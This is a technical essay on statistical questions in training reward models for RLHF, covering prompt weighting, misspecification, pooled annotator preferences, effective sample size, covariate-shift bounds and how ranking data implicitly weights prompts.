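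Without weights, the model predicts 55% on both types, which is 25 points too low on A and 25 points too high on B. With weights, it predicts 40%, which is 40 points too low on A and 10 points too high on B. Because B makes up 80% of the weighted mix, an error of 10 points on B balances one of 40 points on A. The sign changes when A's share falls to 40%, which means a weight on B 1.5 times the weight on A, since the types are equally common in the data.

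If the model instead has a separate parameter for each type, it can fit both types exactly under any positive weights, with θ_A = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and θ_B = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The table compares the three fits on the target mix of 20% A and 80% B. A choice counts as correctly predicted if the annotator picked the response with the higher reward.

| Model | Weights on A and B | Reward for length on A | Reward for length on B | Loss on target mix | Choices correctly predicted on target mix |
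|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 1 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.718 | 40% |
| One parameter | 0.4 and 1.6 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0.673 | 60% |
| One parameter per type | Any positive weights | 1.39 | −0.85 | 0.589 | 72% |

Weighting improves the one-parameter model on the target mix, but it closes only about a third of the gap in loss to the two-parameter model. It also makes the model worse on A, where the annotators prefer longer responses. If the developer can enable the model to tell the two types apart, that helps more than choosing the right weights.

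A small change in reward can have a large effect on the language model trained on it. Suppose a language model initially gives long and short answers equally often, and the developer trains it by reinforcement learning with a penalty strength β of 0.1. The optimal policy's ratio of long to short answers is e^(θ/β), so 88% of its answers are long when θ = 0.20, but only 2% are when θ = −0.41.

Prompt weights can change the size of a learned reward difference without changing its sign. Xing models the log odds of a choice as the true difference in value multiplied by an attention factor, which is small when the difference is hard to notice. Suppose the true difference between an accurate response and an inaccurate one is always 2, but the attention factor is 1 on everyday questions and 0.25 on technical ones. People then choose the accurate response 88% of the time on everyday questions and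 62% of the time on technical ones. A model with one parameter for accuracy learns a difference of 1.11 if the two kinds of question have equal total weight, and 0.73 if technical questions have 80% of the weight. This change could affect which response gets the higher reward when one is more accurate and the other is better in another way, such as tone.

The compromise also averages probabilities rather than rewards. Suppose annotators chose the longer response on A 99% of the time instead of 80%. A separate parameter for A would rise from 1.39 to 4.60, and the average of the two separate parameters would be 1.87, but the unweighted shared parameter would rise only from 0.20 to 0.60. Once annotators nearly always choose the same response, a stronger preference hardly changes their choices, so it has little effect on the fit.

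### Pooling people with different preferences

Misspecification can come from the annotators as well as the network. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies data in which each person follows the Bradley-Terry model but people have different rewards. The pooled preference probability is then an average of each person's logistic function, but the reward model has to represent it with a single logistic function.

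Suppose half the people strongly prefer response 1 to response 2, and 2 to 3, with a reward difference of 3 each time. The other half are indifferent and choose at random. In the pooled data, 73% prefer 1 to 2, and 73% prefer 2 to 3. A reward that reproduces both figures predicts that 88% prefer 1 to 3. The true figure is 75%, because the indifferent half still split evenly. No single reward reproduces the pooled choices, even though each person fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

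Prompt weights make no difference to this problem if the model can set the rewards on each prompt freely. They can matter if the model shares parameters between prompts and the proportion of indifferent people varies from prompt to prompt, because the weights then affect how strong a preference the model learns.

Pooling causes another problem, even if the reward reproduces every pooled probability. Aouad and colleagues want the reward to represent the average of people's rewards, but pooled choices may not reveal that average. In a version of their example, 70% of people have a reward of 1 for an option relative to the alternative, and 30% have a reward of −10, so the average is −2.3. The first group chooses the option 73% of the time and the second almost never does. Overall, people choose it in 51% of comparisons, so the model gives it a slightly positive reward. With only one pair, the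 model already fits the choice probability exactly, so prompt weights cannot correct the result.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how the standard fit combines people when rewards are linear. Each person has a vector of coefficients b, which multiply the features of a response, and the differences in features between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted coefficients are then proportional to

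$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[v(b)\,b\big],$$

where v(b) is the average variance of the choices of a person with coefficients b. Someone with stronger preferences makes more predictable choices, so v(b) is smaller and the person's influence grows less than in proportion to b. In simulations with personas based on real users, a standard reward model disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues reduced this to 8% by replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with one that depends only on which response has the higher reward.

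The same derivation applies if the coefficients vary between types of prompt instead of between people. Each type's effective weight is its share of the weighted mix multiplied by v(b). A developer who sets the weights to represent 20% A and 80% B minimizes the average divergence on that mix, but the fitted coefficients are generally not a 20:80 average of the coefficients that suit each type alone.

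### Large reward models that neglect the prompt

The one-parameter model is much cruder than a real reward model. A network with billions of parameters can distinguish prompts that call for an explanation from those that call for a quick fact, and reward length accordingly. If large networks are close to well-specified, prompt weights should have little effect on what they learn from plentiful data. This objection already applies with unlimited data, and a network large enough to fit every training label raises further questions about the course of training.

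A network may not learn to use the prompt even if it has the capacity to. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that different comparisons usually contain different responses, so a model can reduce its training loss by learning which responses look better while largely ignoring the prompts. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, on two of the datasets used to train it. When they replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset, the reward gaps between the chosen and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values.

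The scores themselves are more sensitive. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a random wrong prompt lowers a response's score by about 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. The two results are compatible because a wrong prompt can lower both responses' scores by similar amounts, which leaves the gap between them, and therefore the Bradley-Terry loss, nearly unchanged. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the question generally changed the reward for a worked solution less than removing steps of the solution did. This suggests that the reward depends largely on the solution's internal coherence, although this test also measured scores rather than gaps.

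Swapping prompts at random is also an imperfect test of preferences. Neither response answers the new prompt, so it is unclear which one people would choose. A model could be insensitive to such swaps and still be right on realistic prompts. Prompts that reverse the correct preference provide stronger evidence.

Mao and colleagues constructed such a dataset from SHP, a collection of preferences between replies to Reddit posts. For a random half of the comparisons, they added a copy with the labels reversed and an instruction at the end of the prompt that justified the reversal. The instruction asked for a response as short as possible if people had chosen the longer one, and as long as possible otherwise. As with types A and B, the right preference depends on the prompt, but here a single sentence in the prompt is enough to tell the two kinds apart.

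A Llama model with one billion parameters trained on this mix averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. The same model trained only on original comparisons averaged 52.0%. The reward gaps showed that the model trained on the mix had learned to strongly prefer the responses that people had originally rejected, probably because length alone predicts the reversed labels, which makes them easier to learn than the original ones. The added instruction was in the model's input, but the model in effect learned one compromise for both kinds of prompt.

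Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by changing which comparisons the model trained on. For each pair of responses, they calculated a "prompt-free" gap, which is the number that must be subtracted from the reward gap under every prompt to make the two responses equally preferred on average. They then prioritised comparisons where this gap did not strongly favour the chosen response. The score rose to 51.6%, almost the level reached without the reversed comparisons. Although this method does not weight prompts, the result shows that changing the emphasis of training can change the compromise.

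Random guessing scores about 50% on RewardBench, so these small models learned little that carried over to it. Results with larger models are more informative about current practice, though less controlled. With an eight-billion-parameter model and 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the same method raised the average score from 72% to 82%. Some of that improvement may come from less overfitting, and that part would disappear with unlimited data.

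In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 released reward models and language models acting as judges. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four responses in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the most suitable of the four. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual explanation fits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each response is correct only under its own prompt, so a model that ignored the prompt would score 50% when choosing between two responses and 25% when choosing from all four.

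The best results were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on sets of four. The leading models scored well above a model blind to the prompt, but on pairs they closed only about 40% of the gap between that model and a perfect score. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, whose rewards are implicit in a policy trained by DPO, reached 55.4%, compared with 62.7% for a separate reward model built on the same base. Size helped little. A judge with 235 billion parameters scored 69.77%, about three points above the best judge with seven billion. A perfect score may not be realistic, because language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the right answers follow from the design rather than from human votes. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a large reward model has adapted to every kind of prompt.

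When a model uses the prompt only partially, the weights still matter, but less. Suppose the model recognizes types A and B correctly 80% of the time and can learn separate rewards for length on prompts that look like A and prompts that look like B. Without weights, the fitted rewards are 0.85 and −0.41. With weights of 0.4 on A and 1.6 on B, they are 0.20 and −0.71. The weights no longer change either sign, but they reduce the reward for length on apparent A prompts by three quarters, because B prompts carry half the total weight in that group. As recognition improves, both sets of rewards approach 1.39 and −0.85, and the effect of the weights disappears.

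## Bias, variance and the effective number of comparisons

With unlimited comparisons, the weighted fit in the running example is the best one-parameter fit to the target mix. With 1,000 comparisons, a developer can only estimate that fit, and uneven weights make the estimate noisier because a smaller part of the data supplies most of the information. Weighting therefore helps only if it removes more error than this extra noise adds.

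### Three errors called bias

People who say that importance weighting removes bias may mean any of three errors. One is an error in the measured loss. For the reward model with θ = 1, the expected loss is 0.763 on the training mix and 0.913 on the target mix. With 1,000 comparisons, the unweighted empirical loss has a standard error (its standard deviation across repeated datasets) of 0.016, so it is below 0.913 in practically every dataset. Weighting centres the estimate on 0.913 but raises its standard error to 0.028.

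Exact density ratios remove this bias for any fixed reward model, well-specified or not, but not for a model fitted to the same comparisons, because its loss on its own training data is too low on average. To estimate a fitted model's target loss, a developer needs to apply the weights to held-out comparisons.

The fitted parameters can also approach the wrong value. In the running example, the unweighted fit approaches θ = 0.20 as the data grows, while the best fit on the target mix is −0.41. More comparisons from the training mix do not reduce this error of 0.61, but weights nearly eliminate it, and at 1,000 comparisons the average weighted fit is within 0.001 of −0.41. If the model is well specified, this error is zero even without weights.

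Finally, even the best fit on the target mix may be far from people's preferences. At θ = −0.41, the predicted preference for length is still 40 points too low on A and 10 points too high on B. This error remains even with ideal weights and unlimited data. It is also the error that persisted in Pukdee and colleagues' synthetic test after the learned reward had converged.

Bias can be serious even on one prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a prompt with four responses in two groups. In comparisons between the groups, the average log odds favour the first group, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives the first group a lower average reward than the second.

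### The covariance of the fitted parameters

The noise that weights add is easiest to calculate for a linear reward, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a vector of d features, such as the internal representation of a language model with fixed parameters. For a comparison between y₁ and y₂, let z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), so that the reward difference is θᵀz. Let the label b be 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let s = σ(θᵀz) be the predicted probability that b is 1. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that fitting this reward is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences z. In the running example, length is the only feature and z = 1 when y₁ is the longer response.

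Let θ* be the minimizer of the expected weighted loss and θ̂ the minimizer of the empirical one. The gradient of the loss on one comparison is (s − b)z. At θ*, the weighted gradient averages zero over the whole distribution, but in any particular dataset its average is slightly off. The fit moves away from θ* until the average in the dataset is zero. If H is the rate at which the average gradient changes with the parameters, the required move is

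$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx -H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,(s_i-b_i)\,z_i .$$

The terms of the sum are independent when the comparisons are, so the covariance of the fitted parameters is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,H^{-1}VH^{-1},\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,s(1-s)\,zz^\top\big],\qquad V=\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)^2\,(s-b)^2\,zz^\top\big].$$

Both expectations are over the training distribution, with s evaluated at θ*. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Shimodaira.

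V is the covariance of a single comparison's weighted gradient. It contains the squared weight because multiplying a random quantity by w multiplies its variance by w². H is the curvature of the weighted loss (unrelated to the entropy H(ω)), and the weight is not squared there because it is not squared in the loss. H⁻¹ appears on both sides of V because it converts noise in the gradient into noise in the parameters. If a developer multiplies every weight by ten, V grows a hundredfold and each H⁻¹ shrinks tenfold, so the covariance of the parameters stays the same.

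In the running example, s = 0.4 at θ* = −0.41, and the mean weight is 1, so H = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The squared error (s − b)² is 0.36 when the annotator chose the longer response and 0.16 otherwise, which averages to 0.32 on A and 0.22 on B. Then

$$V=0.5\times0.4^2\times0.32+0.5\times1.6^2\times0.22=0.307,\qquad \frac{V}{H^2}=\frac{0.307}{0.24^2}=5.33.$$

With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of θ̂ is √(5.33/1000) = 0.073. Without weights, H and V are both 0.2475, so the variance is 4.04/n and the standard error is 0.064.

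For an unweighted, well-specified model, H and V are equal because the average of (s − b)² on each pair is s(1 − s), so the covariance simplifies to H⁻¹/n. Software that uses this shorter formula with weights gives wrong standard errors, and the error depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. In the example, the correct standard error is 0.073, but the shorter formula gives 0.065 for weights of 0.4 and 1.6 and 0.041 for weights of 1 and 4, although both sets of weights produce the same fit.

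The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. When a dataset has several comparisons per prompt, their gradients may be correlated, so the developer should sum the gradients for each prompt before squaring them. The formula also requires many more comparisons than parameters.

For neural networks that learn a nonlinear function of the features, the known guarantees are much weaker. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on a capped version of the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, and α and β describe how regular and smooth the true preferences are. With 1,000 features and (1+α)β = 4, ten times as many comparisons lower this bound by about 1%, while the variance of a linear fit would fall by 90%.

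### The standard error of a reward difference

Developers usually care less about θ than about which of two new responses has the higher reward, and by how much. If the new pair has feature difference z₀, the estimated reward difference is θ̂ᵀz₀, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{z_0^\top H^{-1}VH^{-1}z_0}{n}}.$$

In the running example, z₀ = 1 for a long response against a short one, so the standard error is again 0.073. A 95% confidence interval for the reward difference is −0.41 ± 0.14, which corresponds to a 37% to 43% chance that people prefer the longer response. That range includes neither 80% nor 30%. The interval accounts for sampling error around the best shared fit, but not for how badly that fit describes either type of prompt.

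The standard error depends on which features distinguish the new pair. Suppose the model has a second feature, humour, that differs in only 5% of the training comparisons and is unrelated to length. Its entries in H and V are about a twentieth as large as those of a feature that always differs, so the variance of its estimated coefficient is about twenty times as large and the standard error about 4.5 times as large. The same dataset therefore gives a much less reliable reward difference for two responses that differ mainly in humour than for two that differ in length.

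*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reviews when the estimated scores in such models are approximately normal, the property that justifies these intervals. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives intervals for linear rewards, without prompt weights, while also estimating each annotator's reliability. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, its 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. The simulated choices followed the model exactly, so the simulations did not test the intervals under misspecification.

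When two answers come from different language models, Liu, Lu and Sun treat them as independent and add the variances of the two estimated rewards. This is a mistake, because both estimates use the same fitted parameters, so their errors are correlated wherever the answers came from. Suppose length is the only feature, the answers have lengths 3 and 2, and θ̂ has variance 0.0053. Adding the variances gives (9 + 4) × 0.0053, a standard error of 0.26. But the reward difference is (3 − 2)θ̂, which has a standard error of 0.073. If the features had opposite signs, adding the variances would make the standard error too small. Liu, Lu and Sun also give an upper bound that holds for dependent answers, but it is even larger, 0.37 in this example.

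### The effective number of comparisons

The effective sample size summarizes the cost of uneven weights in a single number:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single comparison has all the weight. In the running example, 500 of the 1,000 comparisons have weight 0.4 and the other 500 have weight 1.6. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 500 × 0.16 + 500 × 2.56 = 1,360, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,360, or about 735. The weighted comparisons are worth roughly as much as 735 equally weighted ones.

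The effective number of comparisons falls quickly as the training and target mixes move apart. If 90% of the training prompts were of type A and 10% of type B, the weights for the same target would be 0.22 and 8. The mean squared weight would be 6.44, and 1,000 comparisons would count as only about 155.

n_eff depends only on the weights, so it doesn't account for how noisy the comparisons are. The covariance formula does, and it gives the exact figure for the running example. With n comparisons drawn directly from the target mix, the variance of θ̂ would be (1/0.24)/n, or 4.17/n. The weighted fit has a variance of 5.33/n, so 1,000 weighted comparisons match 1,000 × 4.17/5.33, or about 780, from the target mix. This is higher than the n_eff of 735 because the comparisons with large weights happen to be less noisy, with an average squared error of 0.22 on B against 0.32 on A.

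The discrepancy is bigger when the model has a separate parameter for each type, because weights then don't change the fit. Each parameter is estimated from about 500 comparisons with or without weights, so weighting doesn't increase its variance, but the effective sample size is still 735. The effective sample size measures the increase in variance for parameters that every prompt helps to determine, and overstates it for parameters specific to one type.

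Resampling does not avoid this increase in variance. It can reduce the noise in individual training steps, but the draws still come from the same 1,000 labels, so training to convergence gives the same fit and standard error as weighting. To get the variance of 1,000 comparisons from the target mix, the developer has to collect them, or choose the prompts with the variance in mind from the start.

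### When weighting is worth its variance

Suppose the developer wants θ̂ to be close to θ*, the best fit on the target mix. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Let B be the distance between θ* and the value that the unweighted fit approaches, and let v_w/n and v_u/n be the variances with and without weights. The weighted fit has the smaller expected squared error when

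$$\frac{v_w}{n}<B^2+\frac{v_u}{n},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n>\frac{v_w-v_u}{B^2}.$$

In the running example, the squared bias is 0.61² = 0.367. At 1,000 comparisons, the expected squared error is 0.371 without weights and 0.005 with them. The formula puts the crossover at four comparisons. That is far too few for a large-sample approximation to be reliable, but weighting clearly gives the lower error at any realistic sample size.

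The answer changes if annotators favor longer responses almost equally on the two types of prompt. Suppose they choose the longer response in 56% of comparisons on A and 54% on B. The average on the training mix is still 55%, so the unweighted fit still approaches ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2007. On the target mix the average is 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.54 = 54.4%, so θ* = ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.1765. The bias of the unweighted fit is now only 0.0242, but the variances are close to their earlier values. With H = 0.544 × 0.456 = 0.2481 and V = 0.3377, the weighted fit has a variance of 5.49/n, against 4.04/n without weights.

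| | 80% on A, 30% on B | 56% on A, 54% on B |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted fit approaches | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Weighted fit approaches | −0.405 | 0.176 |
| Squared bias without weights, B² | 0.367 | 0.000586 |
| n × variance, unweighted | 4.04 | 4.04 |
| n × variance, weighted | 5.33 | 5.49 |
| Weighting has the smaller squared error beyond | 4 comparisons | about 2,470 comparisons |

In the second case, the difference in variance is 5.49 − 4.04 = 1.45, and 1.45/0.000586 is about 2,470, so weighting reduces the expected squared error only above about 2,470 comparisons. At 1,000 comparisons, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 0.068 without weights and 0.074 with them. At 10,000, it is 0.031 without weights and 0.023 with them.

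The crossover is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the types. It falls to about 100 comparisons with a gap of 10 points, such as 60% and 50%, and rises to about 10,000 with a gap of one point. A developer doesn't know the gap in advance, but can use the data to estimate roughly which side of the crossover they are on. With a two-point gap, the crossover is at 2,470 comparisons. If half of those are on each type, the standard error of the measured gap is also two points. So if the measured gap is clearly larger than its standard error, the dataset is probably already large enough for weighting to help.

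A developer can reasonably use a criterion other than squared error. If they only need the sign of θ, weighting does harm in the 56% and 54% example. Both fits approach positive values, but the unweighted fit approaches a larger value with less noise. At 1,000 comparisons, it gets the sign wrong about 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the weighted fit. In the original example, though, the unweighted fit almost always gets the sign wrong.

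For the original example, the table breaks down the expected loss on the target mix by source.

| Source of loss, 80% on A and 30% on B | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between annotators | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| One parameter shared by both types | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Fitting to the training mix | 0.045 | 0 |
| Sampling error at 1,000 comparisons | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |

Weighting removes 0.045 of expected loss and adds 0.0001. When the preferences are 56% and 54%, fitting to the wrong mix adds only 0.00007, and at 1,000 comparisons the choice of fit changes the expected loss by about 0.0001 either way. Near the crossover, it makes little difference which fit the developer uses.

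Real reward models have many more parameters, and sampling error grows with the number of parameters. If the features vary in the same way on both types of prompt, a well-specified linear reward has a sampling loss of about d/(2n) without weights and 1.36d/(2n) with them, so weighting adds 0.18d/n. If fitting to the wrong mix adds 0.045 in total, as in the table, weighting lowers the overall loss when there are more than about four comparisons per parameter. For a linear reward with 4,096 features, that is about 16,000 comparisons. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the large-sample formulas are unreliable with so few comparisons per parameter and a penalty on large parameters would change both errors.

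### Which estimator is best

Shimodaira described the two extremes in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). As the sample grows, the density ratio is the best weight function for a misspecified model, and equal weights are best for a correctly specified one. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie in between. Flattening the density ratio is one way to produce intermediate weights. Shimodaira selects the weights by minimizing an estimate of the expected loss, a variant of the information criteria that statisticians use to choose between models.

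This result compares weighted fits with each other and holds only in the limit of large samples. It leaves open whether some cleverer method could beat the unweighted fit in a well-specified model. Ge and colleagues prove that none can, up to constant factors. Their measure is the excess loss, the amount by which the fitted model's loss on the target distribution exceeds the lowest loss available to the model. They show that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, ordinary maximum likelihood (minimizing the unweighted loss) has an excess loss of at most

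$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_T I_S^{-1}\big)\,\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where c is a constant. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions. For a linear reward, each is the matrix H without weights, averaged over the distribution in question. The inverse I_S⁻¹, divided by n, is the covariance of the fitted parameters, and I_T measures how fast the target loss rises as the parameters move away from the truth. The trace of their product adds up the resulting loss over all directions. If the training and target distributions are the same, it equals d, the number of parameters.

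In the model with one parameter per type, the trace is the sum of the ratios of target share to training share, 0.2/0.5 + 0.8/0.5 = 2, the same as with no shift. If only 10% of the training prompts were of type B, the trace would be 0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2, because the parameter that matters most on the target would depend on a tenth of the data, which weighting cannot change.

The upper bound requires the model to be well-specified. The gradient and curvature in the sample must also concentrate around their expected values, the loss must have a bounded third derivative and a single local minimum, and n must exceed a threshold. Under closely related conditions, Ge and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For any estimator, the expected excess loss is at least the trace divided by 50n for some true parameters in a given region. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to constants,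 meaning that no method has a worst-case error smaller by more than a fixed factor.

Importance weighting requires a finite density ratio, but neither bound does. In one example, Ge and colleagues analyze logistic regression, which is the same problem as fitting a linear reward. The training inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, and the target inputs lie on the same sphere shifted by a distance r perpendicular to the true parameter vector. The two spheres have almost no points in common, so the density ratio doesn't exist and weighting is impossible. The unweighted fit still has an excess loss proportional to (d + r²)/n, apart from the logarithmic factor. It can extrapolate from one sphere to the other because the linear form is assumed to be correct on both. The guarantee no longer holds if the linear form is wrong in the region without data.

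In this example, the proof also requires on the order of d⁴(1 + r⁶) comparisons. With d = 100 features and r = 1, that is 200 million, ignoring constant factors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be much higher than necessary, because the proof method was designed to cover many models at once.

Optimality "up to constants" is also too coarse to decide many practical cases. If annotators chose the longer response 40% of the time on both types of prompt, the one-parameter model would be well-specified, and weights of 0.4 and 1.6 would raise the variance by 36%. Bounds that differ by a factor of 50 or more are too far apart to show a difference that small. For mild weights, the argument against weighting a well-specified model comes from Shimodaira's comparison of asymptotic variances. Ge and colleagues' results matter more when the weights are extreme or undefined.

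For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues prove that the unweighted fit can approach the wrong parameters, as it does in the running example. They also show that the weighted fit has an excess loss of at most a constant times Tr(VH⁻¹) log(d/δ)/n, where V and H are the matrices in the covariance formula. In the running example, the trace is 0.307/0.24 = 1.28. The bound requires a finite limit on the density ratio, and the necessary sample size grows with that limit. Ge and colleagues also construct one combination of training distribution, target distribution and possible preferences in which no method can improve on the weighted fit by more than a constant factor, but they do not show that this holds for misspecified models in general.

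They argue that the well-specified case is more relevant because large modern models can represent nearly any relationship and so are "approximately" well-specified. Judging by the crossover calculation, this seems to depend on the amount of data, since a model can be close enough to well-specified for a small dataset but not for a larger one drawn from the same prompts. For example, when the preferences are 56% and 54%, a shared parameter is a good approximation to both, but using one is right with 1,000 comparisons and wrong with 10,000. There is also evidence that released reward models make limited use of the prompt, which is another reason to doubt the argument.

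Whichever fit the developer uses, the training comparisons have to vary in the ways that matter on the target. Pukdee and colleagues bound the estimation error of an unweighted, well-specified reward using a quantity they call connectivity. For each pair of candidate rewards, they divide how much the two disagree on the training comparisons by how much they disagree on test responses, and connectivity is the lowest such ratio. When it is low, two rewards can fit the training data about equally well and still rank test responses differently. Roughly, the trace adds up the difficulty of every direction, while connectivity reflects only the worst one.

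Pukdee and colleagues compared connectivity with accuracy on real data. They fitted a linear reward to features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, and tested all four fits on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many comparisons about safety, had connectivities of 3.3 and 0.85 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and their rewards reached accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had a connectivity of 15.1 and reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training set had a connectivity of 9.0 and reached 82.2%. Pukdee and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy than SHP to larger differences between rewards, which are harder for estimation error to reverse. Four datasets are limited evidence, and the test labels came from another reward model, so some of the gaps may reflect different preferences instead of poor connectivity.

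### A guarantee for the trained policy on new prompts

A developer may care more about the language model trained with the reward, called the policy, than about the reward itself. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the policy's performance when the prompts change, without using prompt weights. Its method trains a policy on comparisons with the DPO loss plus a term that makes the policy imitate a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the data. Let d₀ be the distribution of prompts for which the method optimizes the policy, d₁ a new distribution, and C∞ the largest value of d₁(x)/d₀(x) over all prompts. With high probability, the policy's expected true reward under d₁ is below the best possible by at most a constant times C∞/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of comparisons.

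Moving from d₀ to d₁ can multiply the average shortfall by at most C∞, the largest ratio of d₁ to d₀ on any prompt. This holds because the best policy does at least as well as the trained one on every prompt, so the shortfall is never negative. In the running example, C∞ is 1.6, so a policy that falls short by 0.1 on average over equal numbers of A and B prompts falls short by at most 0.16 on the target mix. The shortfall reaches 0.16 if the policy matches the best policy on A and falls short by 0.2 on B.

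C∞ can be much more pessimistic than the effective sample size. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 0.01% of d₀ and 1% of d₁, and all other prompts keep their relative shares. Then C∞ is 100, which makes the bound 100 times as large. Importance weights for the same shift would only halve the effective sample size, because few prompts have the large weight.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of rewards being considered (the well-specified case), so it does not protect against the bias that weights are meant to remove. It also requires the comparisons to cover the kinds of responses that the best policy would give. Its constant includes the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the result shows how the shortfall shrinks with more data but does not give a usable estimate of its size.

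It is hard to check whether C∞ is finite in practice. Liu and colleagues converted the prompts from their training data and from two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, into vectors of 1,536 numbers. They plotted these vectors along the two directions in which the training prompts varied most, and concluded that the training prompts approximately cover the benchmarks. But prompts that overlap in two directions can be completely separate in the other 1,534, and the density ratio depends on all 1,536.

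## Weights hidden in how comparisons are collected

A loss without explicit weights still weights prompts, because each prompt counts in proportion to its number of comparisons. Suppose a dataset has as many A prompts as B prompts, but six comparisons for each A prompt and one for each B prompt. The weights are then 1.71 for A and 0.29 for B, and the shared parameter in the running example is 0.99 instead of 0.20.

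### Rankings of different lengths

Ranking data can easily give prompts unequal weights. A person who ranks K responses implicitly makes K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so a ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. If a developer pools all the pairs, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as a prompt with four.

This problem arose with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine responses. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the model overfitted in a single pass through the data. A response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so it could contribute to eight separate updates in that pass.

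"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" put all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch, instead of shuffling them across the dataset, and divided their loss by the number of pairs. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The reward model scored each response once instead of once for every pair it appeared in, which saved computation, and accuracy on validation data improved.

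Putting all of a prompt's pairs in one batch changes the course of training but not the objective. Dividing a prompt's loss by its number of pairs changes the objective only if that number varies between prompts. If every prompt has four responses, and so six pairs, dividing scales the whole loss by 1/6, which doesn't move the minimum. If prompts have four to nine responses, they have 6 to 36 pairs, and dividing removes this sixfold difference in weight.

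Each prompt's loss also has to be divided by its number of pairs before averaging over prompts. The InstructGPT formula puts the dividing factor in front of an expectation over comparisons. Read literally, the formula has a single constant there, which would not affect the balance between prompts. The researchers dropped ties, so a prompt's weight also depends on whether the divisor counts them. If 12 of the 36 pairs in a ranking are ties, dividing the remaining loss by 36 gives the prompt a weight of 2/3, and dividing by 24 gives it a weight of 1.

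Lambert writes that developers today still typically keep a prompt's comparisons in one batch and average their losses, though he cites balance between prompts as a reason in addition to preventing overfitting. Averaging restores the mix of prompts that the developer drew, which may not be the target mix.

### What correlated comparisons are worth

Thirty-six pairs from one ranking contain less information than 36 independent comparisons. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good and a person ranks them at random. If response 1 lands above response 2, it probably ranks high, so it has a two-thirds chance of also landing above response 3. If each pair were labeled independently, that chance would be one half.

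For a linear reward fitted to the pairs, these correlations can be added up exactly when the responses are equally good. A ranking of K responses is then worth

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

independent comparisons, each between two fresh responses. That is 3.6 for a ranking of four and 10.8 for a ranking of nine. The longer ranking has six times as many pairs but only three times as much information.

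In a well-specified model, where prompt weights affect only the variance, the best weight for the longer ranking is therefore three times that of the shorter one. If half the prompts have four responses and half have nine, pooling the pairs gives a variance 6% above the minimum, and averaging within each prompt gives one 33% above it. Averaging looks better if a prompt's pairs share other errors, such as one annotator's misreading of the question, because a long ranking then adds even less. In a misspecified model, the case for averaging is that the length of a ranking shouldn't determine which prompts the reward model fits best.

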